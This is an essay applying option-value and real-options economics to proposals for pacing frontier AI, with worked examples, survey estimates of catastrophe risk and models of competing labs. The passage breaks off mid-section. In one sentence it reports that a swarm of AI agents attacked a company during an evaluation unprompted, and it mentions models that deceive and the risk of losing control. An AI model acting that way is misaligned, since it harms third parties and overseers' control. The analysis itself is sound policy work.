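# Why the environmental and investment option-value analogy may fail for frontier AI

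## How the value of waiting is calculated and why it is applied to AI

In economics, the option value of a decision is what someone gains by keeping a choice open while information is still coming in. For example, a government might be able to flood a valley for a dam either this year or next year. Waiting delays the electricity, but the flooding can't be undone, and a year of study might show that the valley is worth more than the dam. Economists developed a way to calculate this value in the 1970s, with land and water projects in mind. Over the next twenty years, others extended the method to factories and other business investments.

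By 2026 the same reasoning had become part of the debate over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date and the work of building stronger ones. Some company executives, researchers and policy analysts now favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing, staging or pausing the growth of frontier capabilities. Few of them write down an equation, but their reasoning is similar. They argue that a dangerous system might be impossible to withdraw and that researchers are still learning how to make such systems safe, so the benefits of a delay may outweigh its drawbacks. The strength of this argument depends on what the economists proved and what they had to assume.

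### Land that nobody can restore

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that researchers studying pollution damage treated something probabilistic as certain. A planner can account for uncertainty by using expected values, which means weighting each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who does only this will still develop too readily if the development is irreversible and the planner will know more later.

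A planner who preserves a forest can still cut it down after learning that it has little value, but one who cuts it down cannot undo the decision after learning that it had great value. Preserving the forest therefore lets the planner act on later information, a benefit that a simple expected-value calculation leaves out. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value, meaning the part of a delay's value that comes from what the decision-maker learns during it. The French economist Claude Henry published a matching result in the same year and named it the irreversibility effect.

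The term is "quasi-option value" because economists already used "option value" for a premium that arises when people dislike risk. Arrow and Fisher's planner doesn't dislike risk and cares only about the average result, but still has a reason to wait. This matters for the AI debate because critics sometimes treat the case for delay as a matter of temperament.

Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) reduces the theory to two periods and a yes-or-no choice. In the first period, the decision-maker either alters an ecosystem or preserves it. Altering it leaves no further decision, while preserving it allows a second choice in the next period, once the uncertainty has gone. A decision-maker who expects to learn finds the best second-period action for each state of the world and then averages the resulting values. One who does not expect to learn first averages each action's value across the states,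 then picks a single action for all of them. Quasi-option value is the difference between the two results, and it is never negative because the decision-maker can ignore the information.

### The calculation in numbers

Suppose a single developer can build and release a powerful new technology, and that this step is irreversible. It yields 100 if the technology is safe and −400 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 0.1. Staying out yields 0 in either case. The developer can also wait for one period, which multiplies all later payoffs by 0.9 because later benefits are worth less than immediate ones. These figures are only illustrative.

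| Plan | If safe (chance 0.9) | If dangerous (chance 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Wait, learn the answer, then decide | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go | 90 | −360 | 45 |
| Never go | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50, which is more than zero, so a developer who sees the choice as now-or-never goes ahead. If waiting reveals for certain whether the technology is safe, the developer proceeds in nine cases out of ten and stays out in the tenth, so waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0) = 81. If waiting reveals nothing, the developer takes the same gamble one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45.

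The quasi-option value is therefore 81 − 45 = 36. As the table shows, a developer who has learned the answer avoids a 10% chance of a discounted loss of 360, which is an expected loss of 0.1 × 360 = 36.

The value of waiting, by contrast, is the expected gain from postponing the irreversible step compared with taking it now, which in the example is 81 − 50 = 31. This is 5 lower than the previous figure because it includes the loss from delay itself. A gamble worth 50 today is worth only 45 next period if nobody learns anything in between. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a volume on environmental cost-benefit analysis, states that delay brings no gain if the ignorance cannot be resolved, and that the size of the gain when it can be resolved is an empirical question.

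A positive quasi-option value does not imply that waiting is best. If a delay multiplies payoffs by 0.5 instead of the earlier 0.9, waiting is worth 45 with full information and 25 without it. The quasi-option value is still positive, at 20, but going now is better because it is still worth 50. Traeger gives a similar case, in which a project costs 1 at once and then pays 4 or nothing with equal chances. Waiting to learn the payoff is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above two-thirds. Below that, the quasi-option value remains positive, but the right decision is to start at once. Since the quasi-option value cannot be negative, showing only that it is positive establishes very little.

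A developer can also make the opposite mistake. In the base example, going now is worth 50 and the quasi-option value is only 36, so a developer who compared just those two figures would wrongly go ahead. The comparison omits the value of still being able to carry out the project later. Traeger calls this value, assuming the developer learns nothing by waiting, the simple option value, and in the example it is 45 (third row of the table). Under his decision rule, going now is right only if its net present value (expected benefits minus costs, at today's worth) exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Here 50 is less than 36 + 45 = 81, so the developer should wait.

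### From forests to factories

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that may build a factory holds something close to a financial call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset of uncertain value later at a set price. When the asset is a project and the price is the cost of carrying it out, economists call it a real option. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* summarises the three conditions under which Dixit and Pindyck expect such an option to matter: the company cannot recover all of its spending if it changes its mind, the rewards are uncertain, and the company has some freedom over when to start.

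Building the factory gives up the option to wait. The value of that option is therefore a cost of building, like steel and wages, but the ordinary rule of investing whenever expected benefits exceed costs leaves it out. This leads to the book's best-known result, that a project's expected benefits must exceed its direct costs by a margin before it is worth starting.

The margin can be very large. With the loss still at 400 and the chance of danger at 0.1, the expected loss is 40. Going now beats never going if the payoff in the safe case exceeds about 44, because nine-tenths of 44.4 covers that loss. Going now beats waiting for full information only if the safe payoff exceeds about 444. By not waiting, the developer gains only the tenth of the safe payoff that a delay would have removed, and the expected value of that tenth has to cover the whole expected loss. The threshold is therefore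 ten times higher, with no change in the project or its risks. It rises further as the loss from delay shrinks. If a delay reduced the safe payoff by only 1 per cent, that payoff would have to exceed about 4,444.

Dixit and Pindyck measure the option as the difference between the best result available to someone who may act now or later and the best available to someone who must act now or never. In the example that is 81 − 50 = 31, which matches the value of waiting because going now is better than never going. Fisher argued in 2000 that this was the same quantity as the quasi-option value he and Arrow had defined, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two differ. Traeger restates their correction in a way that can be applied to the example, where the 31 is the 36 gained from learning minus the 5 lost through delay. He concludes that the Dixit–Pindyck figure is more convenient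 for making a decision, while the quasi-option value and its companion better show where the gain comes from. The second use matters more in the argument over frontier AI, because the parties mostly disagree about whether anyone would learn anything during a pause.

### How the argument reached AI

Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the investment version to AI before the pace of AI development became a political issue. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical system with abilities at least as broad as a human's. Their model has one actor, a firm or a state agency, which spends a constant amount on research and decides at every moment whether to launch what it has, continue researching, or give up.

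The profit available at launch changes in jumps. Breakthroughs raise it, as the advances in deep learning did around 2006, and backlashes lower it. Gries and Naudé's example of a backlash is the Lighthill Report of 1973, a critical British review after which investment in the field fell. The actor cannot foresee when a jump will happen or how large it will be. Profits continue to jump after launch, because new uses may emerge and governments may restrict or even nationalise the product.

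Their launch rule shows how the Dixit–Pindyck margin arises. While the firm waits, it holds an option whose value F rises with the profit Y it could earn by launching. The solution has the form F = B × Y^β, where B is a constant and β is a number above 1 that depends on the discount rate and the pattern of the jumps. Two conditions determine the profit level at which the firm should launch. First, the option's value at that level must equal the value of launching, which is the present value of the expected profits minus the accumulated research cost. Second, both values must be rising at the same rate there as Y increases, because otherwise the firm could do better by launching slightly earlier or later.

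Solving the pair gives a simple answer. The present value of the profits must reach the research cost multiplied by β/(β − 1). If β is 3, the profits have to be worth one and a half times the cost. If β is 2, they have to be worth twice the cost, and as β falls towards 1 the required multiple grows without limit. (One oddity of the set-up is that money already spent on research counts in the launch decision, although the firm cannot get it back whatever it does.)

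Gries and Naudé find that more frequent or larger jumps have no definite effect on the launch date in general, and bring it forward only under certain conditions, chiefly that breakthroughs outweigh backlashes. When the prospects after launch look good enough, the firm prefers to release its first workable prototype, even if it is imperfect and may carry safety risks. Gries and Naudé conclude that the effort would take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs, leaving only governments and very large companies. They also conclude that with so few players, an arms race might be easier to avoid than people had thought. These results are interpretations of the model's algebra, since they do not estimate any of its quantities.

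The model differs from later proposals in two ways. It includes harm to other people only to the extent that the harm reduces the firm's profits. It also assumes that the firm postpones the launch while research continues at full speed, whereas advocates of pacing want to postpone part of the research itself.

Their language is nonetheless the language of options. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes the figure that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the warning that full self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control. The company therefore wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", in the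 words that Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes, so that institutions and alignment research could keep up. (Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.)

According to CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*, the company cautioned that a slowdown by one firm alone could backfire, and it wanted several leading laboratories to agree on what would trigger a pause and what would end it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes the company's stated reason for a pause, which is "to give ourselves more time to deal with its immense implications". The Project disputes the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. In the example, this is an objection to the −400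 and the 0.1, which have to be accepted before the question of waiting arises.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used the language of option value even more openly in an essay later that year. The essay responded to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies asked governments to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan read the letter as a case for building the option to pace, and listed "creating option value for international cooperation" among the goals for American policy. They wanted cheap preparations that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small, and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

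In the example, a developer who must either proceed now or never proceed gets 50, while one who can also wait gets 81. The ability to wait is therefore worth 31, and it makes sense to spend up to that amount to acquire it. Anthropic's June statement and Fist and Khan's essay are about having this ability, which is a separate matter from deciding whether to use it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI systems were speeding up the building of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, though nobody had asked them to. His central claim is that if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", and they spent it on alignment, they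 could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he has in mind for the extra time: more reliable operations, alignment, more testing, and interpretability, the science of understanding what happens inside a model.

Amodei also writes that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he thought studying them for alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value in ordinary words. On his account, a pause in 2023 would have matched the third row of the table, a wait that yields no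 information and is worth 45, while a pause in 2026 would be much closer to the second row. He gives no probability of disaster, with or without the extra time, so readers cannot check how close.

Amodei also expects waiting to make the technology safer, a possibility that Arrow, Fisher and Henry left out. In their model the danger is a fact of nature, and waiting reveals it without changing it. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explicitly rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, distinguishes the two reasons for delay. A decision-maker may expect to choose with better information later, or may expect the action itself to become more beneficial.

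If a period of safety research reveals nothing about whether the technology is dangerous but cuts the chance of danger from 0.1 to 0.05, going ahead after the wait is worth 0.9 × (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400) = 67.5, compared with 50 from going now. Even a cut to just under 0.09 would justify the delay. The OECD's warning about delay without learning therefore holds only if nothing else improves during the wait, and safety work alone could support Amodei's argument.

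People disagree about how long such a wait should last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years are necessary to make the risk very small. Anthropic's first concrete commitment is to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this commitment with dismay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

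### Five conditions

Each line of the calculation depends on assumptions. For land and factories, these are often close enough to the truth that analysts leave them unstated. Anyone who applies the argument to frontier AI relies on five of them.

1. The decision-maker has usable probabilities. The example starts from a 0.1 chance of danger and a known payoff in each case. Quasi-option value is a difference between two expected values, so without those inputs there is nothing to subtract.

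2. There is one decision-maker. The 81 from waiting includes a payoff of 90 that the developer collects in the second period, and this assumes that nobody else has taken the step in the meantime. The same goes for the danger: the zero in the second row means that no harm occurs when the developer stays out.

3. Information arrives during the wait. All 36 points of quasi-option value depend on it. The model also has the information come with the passage of time, while the forest stands or the site lies empty. An ecologist can study a valley without flooding it. If knowledge came only from taking the step, the developer who waited would end up with 45.

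4. The damage grows gradually. The example has a single step, and the developer knows which step it is. A technology that advances through many steps calls for the same decision again and again, each time in the light of what the last step did. That works when harm rises along with the level of development, as when a planner clears a forest one stand at a time, because modest damage at one level then serves as a warning about the next.

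5. The delay is cheap and reversible. In the example it costs a tenth of later payoffs, and the developer can end it after one period and proceed as if nothing had happened. A delay that nobody could lift would itself be an irreversible step, and the option-value argument would then apply to the delay as well. The Center for Growth and Opportunity makes this point about regulation in general, on the ground that governments rarely strike a rule from the books after they have adopted it.

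## When the probabilities cannot be estimated

The values of 50 for going ahead and 81 for waiting both depend on an assumed 0.1 chance of danger, so a critic who thinks nobody can know the chance of an AI catastrophe will reject both. Economists use the term deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty, for situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model. The critic's objection is that frontier AI is such a situation, while option calculations were designed for measurable risks.

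### What an option calculation needs

An analyst needs a probability for each outcome. *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, a guide to climate adaptation methods, describes the usual procedure of setting out the outcomes and the decision-maker's responses in a decision tree before averaging.

The analyst also needs a probability for what the decision-maker will learn by waiting. The example doesn't show this need because it assumes that waiting reveals the truth with certainty. In practice, a period of study might reveal a danger or miss it, and the gain from waiting depends on how likely each outcome is.

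The investment version of the theory also requires an estimate of volatility, meaning how widely the project's value swings over time. In Gries and Naudé's launch rule, the pattern of jumps takes the place of volatility. In finance, the standard way to price an option is to build a portfolio of securities that pays exactly what the option would pay. The two must cost the same, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. McKinsey, explaining the idea to managers, wrote that the original techniques required the uncertainty to come from a commodity with a world market, such as oil, natural gas or gold.

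An oil field comes close to meeting all of these demands. Oil has a daily price with a long record of swings, and geologists know how often wells in similar rock have succeeded. A sea wall meets some of them. Engineers have records of past floods, although Infometrics and PS Consulting's *Flood Protection* (2015), a study of the Hutt River in New Zealand, acknowledges that the record is too short to give a reliable mean and variance. The larger gap is that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scenarios for greenhouse gas concentrations have no assigned probabilities, as *The Scenario Culture* (2019) points out.

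The probability of an AI catastrophe cannot be estimated from past cases, because there are none, or from market prices. Share prices of AI companies reflect the profits that shareholders expect and leave out most of the harm to everyone else. A market also could not price a claim that pays out on human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect.

Analysts often fill such gaps with assumptions. Ginbo, Di Corato and Hoffmann (2020), in *Investing in climate change adaptation and mitigation*, reviewed 67 real-options studies. Modellers typically assumed that some quantity followed a standard random process, a choice that Ginbo and colleagues think should in principle rest on data. More than 55 per cent of the studies modelled uncertainty about markets, mainly prices, but only 31 per cent explicitly modelled uncertainty about the climate. Some flood studies included several climate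 futures, and one research team gave low, medium and high emissions equal probability. Equal weights are as much an assumption as any others, even though they may look neutral.

### Kwakkel's objection and the replies to it

Kwakkel (2020), in *Is real options analysis fit for purpose in supporting climate adaptation planning*, concluded that the method was unsuitable for climate adaptation planning. An option's value is the difference in value between a flexible plan and an inflexible one. One of his objections is that it is usually unclear which inflexible plan to use as the baseline, and the choice changes the option's value. In the example, the ability to wait is worth 31 compared with going now and 81 compared with never going.

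Kwakkel also argues that the probabilities of climate scenarios are meaningless over such long horizons, and that an average over scenarios may not match the result in any of them. In the example, going now has an expected value of 50, but the developer will end up with either 100 or −400. This second objection would apply even if everyone knew the probabilities. It is a weak objection to an insurer's calculations, because an insurer faces thousands of similar risks and the average describes its yearly results fairly well, but a stronger one to a choice that a society makes once.

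*The Economics of Climate Adaptation* (2024) reports both Kwakkel's verdict and the more practical concern that real options analysis needs far more data than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, for which many studies already lack enough data.

The same issue of the journal carried a defence of real options analysis, *The added value of real options analysis for climate change adaptation* (Wreford, Dittrich and van der Pol, 2020). It distinguishes the traditional method, which works from known risks, from a newer one built on scenarios. The newer method values flexibility separately under each scenario and does not combine the results into a precise expected value. It therefore needs no weights, but it leaves the planner with a list of conditional answers. A flexible design is worth one amount if the sea rises quickly and another if it rises slowly, and somebody still has to decide how seriously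 to take each scenario.

Stroombergen and Lawrence (2021), in *Economic Evaluation Methodologies to Support Proactive Adaptation to Sea-level Rise*, responded explicitly to Kwakkel and proposed a way to make that decision. The analyst asks how likely a scenario would have to be to change the choice, rather than the usual question of how likely it is.

Stroombergen and Lawrence illustrate this with an umbrella. Rain would do $500 of damage to someone without one. An umbrella costs $100 and limits the damage to $100, so buying one costs $100 in total if it stays dry and $200 if it rains. Buying and not buying have equal expected costs when the chance of rain is 25 per cent, which they call the cut-off probability. The buyer only needs to judge whether rain is more or less likely than that. If a $50 jacket that limits the damage to $250 is also available, the umbrella is the best choice only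 when the chance of rain is above 33 per cent, so a cheaper partial measure raises the cut-off for the more expensive one.

### The New Zealand applications

The Hutt River study applied this method to a regional council's real choice between a cheaper flood defence, Option 4, and a stronger one, Option 2C. Construction and expected flood damage under Option 4 would total about $126 million if the climate stayed as it was and $202 million under a high-emissions scenario. Option 2C would cost $136 million and $154 million in the same two cases. If the council could not change its choice later, the stronger defence would be better whenever the chance of the high-emissions scenario exceeded 16.4 per cent.

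The council could also build Option 4 first and upgrade around 2045, which would cost $183 million under the high-emissions scenario. Infometrics and PS Consulting report that this flexibility raises the cut-off to 48.2 per cent. But they compare the expected cost of the flexible plan with the cost of Option 2C if that scenario were certain. If the scenario is given the same probability for both plans, the study's figures give a cut-off of about 25 per cent. The ability to upgrade later still favours starting with the cheaper defence, but by much less than Infometrics and PS Consulting report.

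The cut-offs also depend on other assumptions. The published figure of 48.2 per cent assumes a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. It falls to 41.7 per cent at a rate of 1.5 per cent and rises to 71.3 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. The cut-off varies more in Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Real Options Analysis of Strategies to Manage Coastal Hazard Risks* (2017). At Westshore, a beach settlement, protective work was worth paying for if the chance of the study's climate scenario exceeded 64.1 per cent. A discount rate of 1.5 per cent lowered the cut-off to 23.5 per cent, while at 6 per cent doing nothing was the best plan. High construction costs raised the cut-off to 92.4 per cent. Calculating a cut-off avoids the need to estimate a disputed probability, but makes the result's dependence on the other assumptions more visible.

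Even so, the Westshore analysts recommended adding sand to the beach first, because several of the leading plans began that way and the council could decide on barriers or retreat decades later. Hunt found something similar when he compared stronger defences with a new inland route. The option values were sizeable and varied with the weight he gave to pessimistic scenarios, but they did not change which project ranked higher.

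NIWA's *Real Options Analysis* describes two later studies by the New Zealand research institute's coastal programme, which estimated how likely serious sea-level rise must be for each adaptation to be worthwhile. For restoring wetlands, the threshold was about 24 per cent on the lower Waikato River and 9.3 per cent on the lower Kaituna. For stronger flood banks and drainage, it was about 65 and 78.2 per cent. These thresholds are far enough apart that a planner who thinks serious sea-level rise is roughly as likely as not can choose wetlands without a precise forecast, provided the uncertain values that the studies put on wetlands are about right.

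Stroombergen and Lawrence (2022), in *A novel illustration of real options analysis*, judged the method fit for purpose and noted that the Hutt and Hawke's Bay analyses had formed part of actual decisions. Stroombergen works at Infometrics and Lawrence at PS Consulting, so they are not neutral judges. Their applications show that councils can use option reasoning without agreed probabilities, but nobody will know for decades whether the councils chose well.

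### How far apart the AI estimates are

A cut-off helps only if people can tell which side of it they are on. They can use tide gauges and physical models to judge this for sea-level rise, but for AI they have to rely mostly on each other's opinions.

Three projects collected such opinions systematically. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the argument and asked them to find out why they disagreed.

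| Who answered | When | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | The same outcome, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| Superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
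| AI experts (Karger and colleagues) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate is more than 160 times the sceptical group's, and neither group moved much towards the other during the project. The forecasts also concern different events. When Karger and colleagues asked about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' median rose to about 2 per cent and the AI experts' to 12 per cent.

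The two answers from Grace and colleagues are a reason for particular caution. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so it cannot be a more likely cause than all the ways combined, yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so they did not necessarily contradict themselves, but small changes in wording evidently affected the answers. All of these answers also predate the systems and incidents that changed Amodei's mind.

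Other estimates come from participants in the debate. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, but did not define the event as tightly as the surveys did. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, gives 75 per cent if takeoff, the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, happens at full speed. Because that figure assumes full speed, it is consistent with a lower overall estimate from someone who expects governments or companies to slow down. *The Scenario Culture* explains that when decision-makers can influence how a scenario develops, its probability depends on what they do. There may therefore be no single probability of AI catastrophe that is fixed before anyone chooses a pace.

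### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against using these figures. They consider three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but no past events resemble human extinction by AI. The second is to use theory, as astronomers use physics and the record of craters to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which they see no reason for a government to treat as a measurement.

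Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections, wars and prices is little evidence that a forecaster can judge very small probabilities, and so does little to support their estimates of AI risk. The usual scoring rules barely penalise a forecaster who gives 1 per cent to events that happen once in a thousand times, and it would take a very large number of resolved questions to reveal the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI risk are more likely to study it.

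Their argument is also political. A democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a guess expressed as a percentage is not such a reason. A supporter of pacing can answer that permission to proceed also needs a justification, because if the technology is dangerous, many of the people exposed to it never accepted that the risk was small.

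The writer Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that a percentage states a belief more precisely than a word such as "unlikely", but doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone can give 50 per cent both to a coin toss they understand well and to a question they know nothing about. This is a good argument for stating probabilities but a weaker one for relying on them, because a government about to impose a costly delay needs to know how much evidence there is.

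A stronger reply is that a government can't avoid judging the probability by refusing to estimate it, because allowing or forbidding a project treats the danger as below or above some cut-off. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. The maxmin rule, minimax regret and robust decision-making are among the methods that try to identify such policies without relying on a single probability. A simpler test is to keep the option-value calculation and vary the probability to see over what range its recommendation stays the same.

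### How much disagreement the advice survives

If p is the chance of danger in the example, going now is worth 100 × (1 − p) − 400 × p, and waiting for full information is worth 90 × (1 − p). Waiting is better when the expected loss it avoids, 400 × p, is greater than the expected benefit given up through delay, 10 × (1 − p). This is true whenever p exceeds 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent.

The table applies this to several of the estimates above. The fifth column shows how many periods the developer could wait before waiting stopped being worthwhile, if each period removed another tenth of the payoff and the answer came only at the end. The last column is for a single period of waiting that may miss a real danger but never raises a false alarm.

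| Chance of danger | Go now | Wait one period, full information | Gain from waiting | Longest worthwhile wait | Share of real dangers the wait must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 98.1 | 89.7 | −8.4 | None | Even 100% is too little |
| 3% | 85 | 87.3 | 2.3 | 1 period | 79% |
| 5% | 75 | 85.5 | 10.5 | 2 periods | 42% |
| 10% | 50 | 81 | 31 | 5 periods | 14% |
| 20% | 0 | 72 | 72 | No limit | Any |

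People who put the danger anywhere between 3 and 20 per cent would all agree that the developer should wait for full information, so option reasoning can be useful without an agreed probability. However, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent and the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent both fall below the break-even probability for waiting.

The break-even probability depends on the payoffs. The example sets the loss at only four times the benefit, and many people would say that human extinction is far worse than that. With a loss of 4,000, waiting is better at any probability above about 0.25 per cent, which includes the superforecasters' estimate. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that extreme losses can completely dominate such averages. The break-even rises if waiting takes away more of the later payoff. If it took away half, the break-even with the original loss would be about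 11 per cent, which is more than the AI researchers' median under either wording. Waiting is therefore better across a wide range of probabilities when the possible loss is very large and delay takes away little of the later payoff.

How long to wait, and how much to give up for it, still depends on the size of the risk. At 3 per cent, the developer should wait one period at most and would gain only 2.3 from it. At 10 per cent, waiting five periods is acceptable, and waiting one gains 31. At 20 per cent, going ahead now is worth nothing, so any wait that ends in a reliable answer is an improvement. Agreeing that the risk is above the break-even is therefore not enough to decide between Anthropic's 14 days and Lifland's many years, since both are forms of waiting.

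### The chance of learning something

These results assume that waiting gives a complete answer. Suppose instead that the chance of danger is 10 per cent, that one period of research would reveal a real danger with probability q, and that the developer goes ahead if the research reveals nothing. The expected value of waiting is then 45 + 36 × q. If q is zero, the developer takes the same gamble one period later, which is worth 45. Perfect detection adds the full quasi-option value of 36. Going ahead now is worth 50, so waiting is better if q is above 5/36, or about 14 per cent.

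At this level of risk, Amodei needs the research to expose only about one real danger in seven. That is a low bar for a research programme, which helps his case. At a risk of 5 per cent, the research would have to expose 42 per cent of real dangers, and at 3 per cent, 79 per cent. People who think the risk is small therefore need more confidence in the research before they can support a delay.

False alarms also increase the share of real dangers that the research must detect. If it would wrongly flag one safe technology in ten as dangerous, the developer needlessly loses some of the benefit, and at a 10 per cent risk the required share rises from 14 to about 36 per cent.

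With the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent, going now is worth −275, so the developer should hold back even if no one learns anything by waiting. The quality of the research matters later, if it finds no danger and the developer must decide whether to trust that result. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if the research would have caught at least about 92 per cent of real dangers.

Researchers have paid much less attention to this second probability than to the first. One careful treatment, from climate economics, is Guthrie's *Optimal Adaptation to Uncertain Climate Change* (2022), which argues that standard real options analysis misdescribes how climate information arrives. In Guthrie's model, a planner watches noisy rainfall data to find out whether a mild or a severe scenario is true. The planner's belief changes faster when the scenarios predict very different rainfall and when the data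 contain little noise, but slowly when the planner is already almost sure of the answer. Because the scenarios look alike in the early decades, the planner learns little at first. Guthrie cites research suggesting that useful learning about some aspects of the climate will take 20 to 50 years.

Guthrie tests a simple rule under which the planner builds now unless building at some fixed later date would give a higher net present value. Although the rule leaves out everything the planner might learn in the meantime, in his stormwater example it captures nearly all of the available benefit for at least the first 40 years. The main reason to delay the pipes is that the need for them grows over time. The case for pausing AI to learn cannot rely on growing need, so it depends much more on how fast the evidence comes in.

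If safe and dangerous AI systems behaved alike in every test that researchers could run, beliefs about AI would also change slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues give some indication of how slowly. They asked their two groups to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and would most change the groups' views on catastrophe by 2100. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap between the groups, roughly 20 percentage points, by about one point.

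## What rivals do to the value of waiting

Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities in the example, the calculation would hold only for a developer with no rivals. Frontier AI has several developers, and any of them can take a step that another has postponed. An option is worth less to its holder if a rival can destroy it, and economists worked out how much less for ordinary investments long before anyone applied the argument to AI.

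### Competition between ordinary investors

A developer with an empty plot can wait to see whether rents rise, but a competitor may build across the street in the meantime and take the tenants. Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2000) uses property development to explain why the fear of preemption (a rival acting first) makes waiting less valuable. Standard real options models left this out because they calculated each investor's best timing in isolation.

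Grenadier (2002) calculated the effect in a model of an industry. Several firms sell the same product, demand fluctuates, and each firm can add capacity in small amounts but cannot recover the money. A monopolist waits a long time to expand, because new capacity lowers the price of everything it already sells. A firm with half the market waits less, because half of that loss falls on its competitor.

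*Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) restates the result as a simple formula. Let g be the percentage by which the price falls when total supply rises by 1 per cent. With n equal firms, a unit of capacity that costs 1 must be worth 1/(1 − g/n) before anyone builds it. If g is 0.5, a monopolist waits until the unit is worth 2, a margin of 100 per cent over its cost. The margin is 33 per cent with two firms and 20 per cent with three. With ten firms it is about 5 per cent, so the large margin that Dixit and Pindyck derived for a single investor almost disappears.

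In Grenadier's model, firms commit to an entire investment plan at the start and never react to each other. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that his result fails once firms can react, because any firm can invest a little sooner and take the growth that the others were waiting for. They found an equilibrium in which the option to delay is worth nothing and every firm invests as soon as expected benefits cover costs.

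That is only one possible outcome of the game. Novy-Marx found another in which firms that react to one another still keep Grenadier's margins, and a third in which they wait as long as a monopolist would. The third requires each firm to see what the others are doing and respond at once when one invests early.

Rivals may also both delay. In a 2002 model of research races by the economist Helen Weeds, summarised in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), enough uncertainty about the technology can outweigh the fear of losing the race. So waiting can still have value when a firm has a rival. But in these older models a firm that fails loses only what it invested and a firm that stays out loses nothing, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI laboratory could also harm the others.

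### The example with two laboratories

Suppose a second laboratory might release the same technology while the first one waits, and would take the whole prize if it did. The first laboratory would then get nothing if the technology is safe and still lose 400 if it is dangerous, so being overtaken has an expected value of 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 400 = −40.

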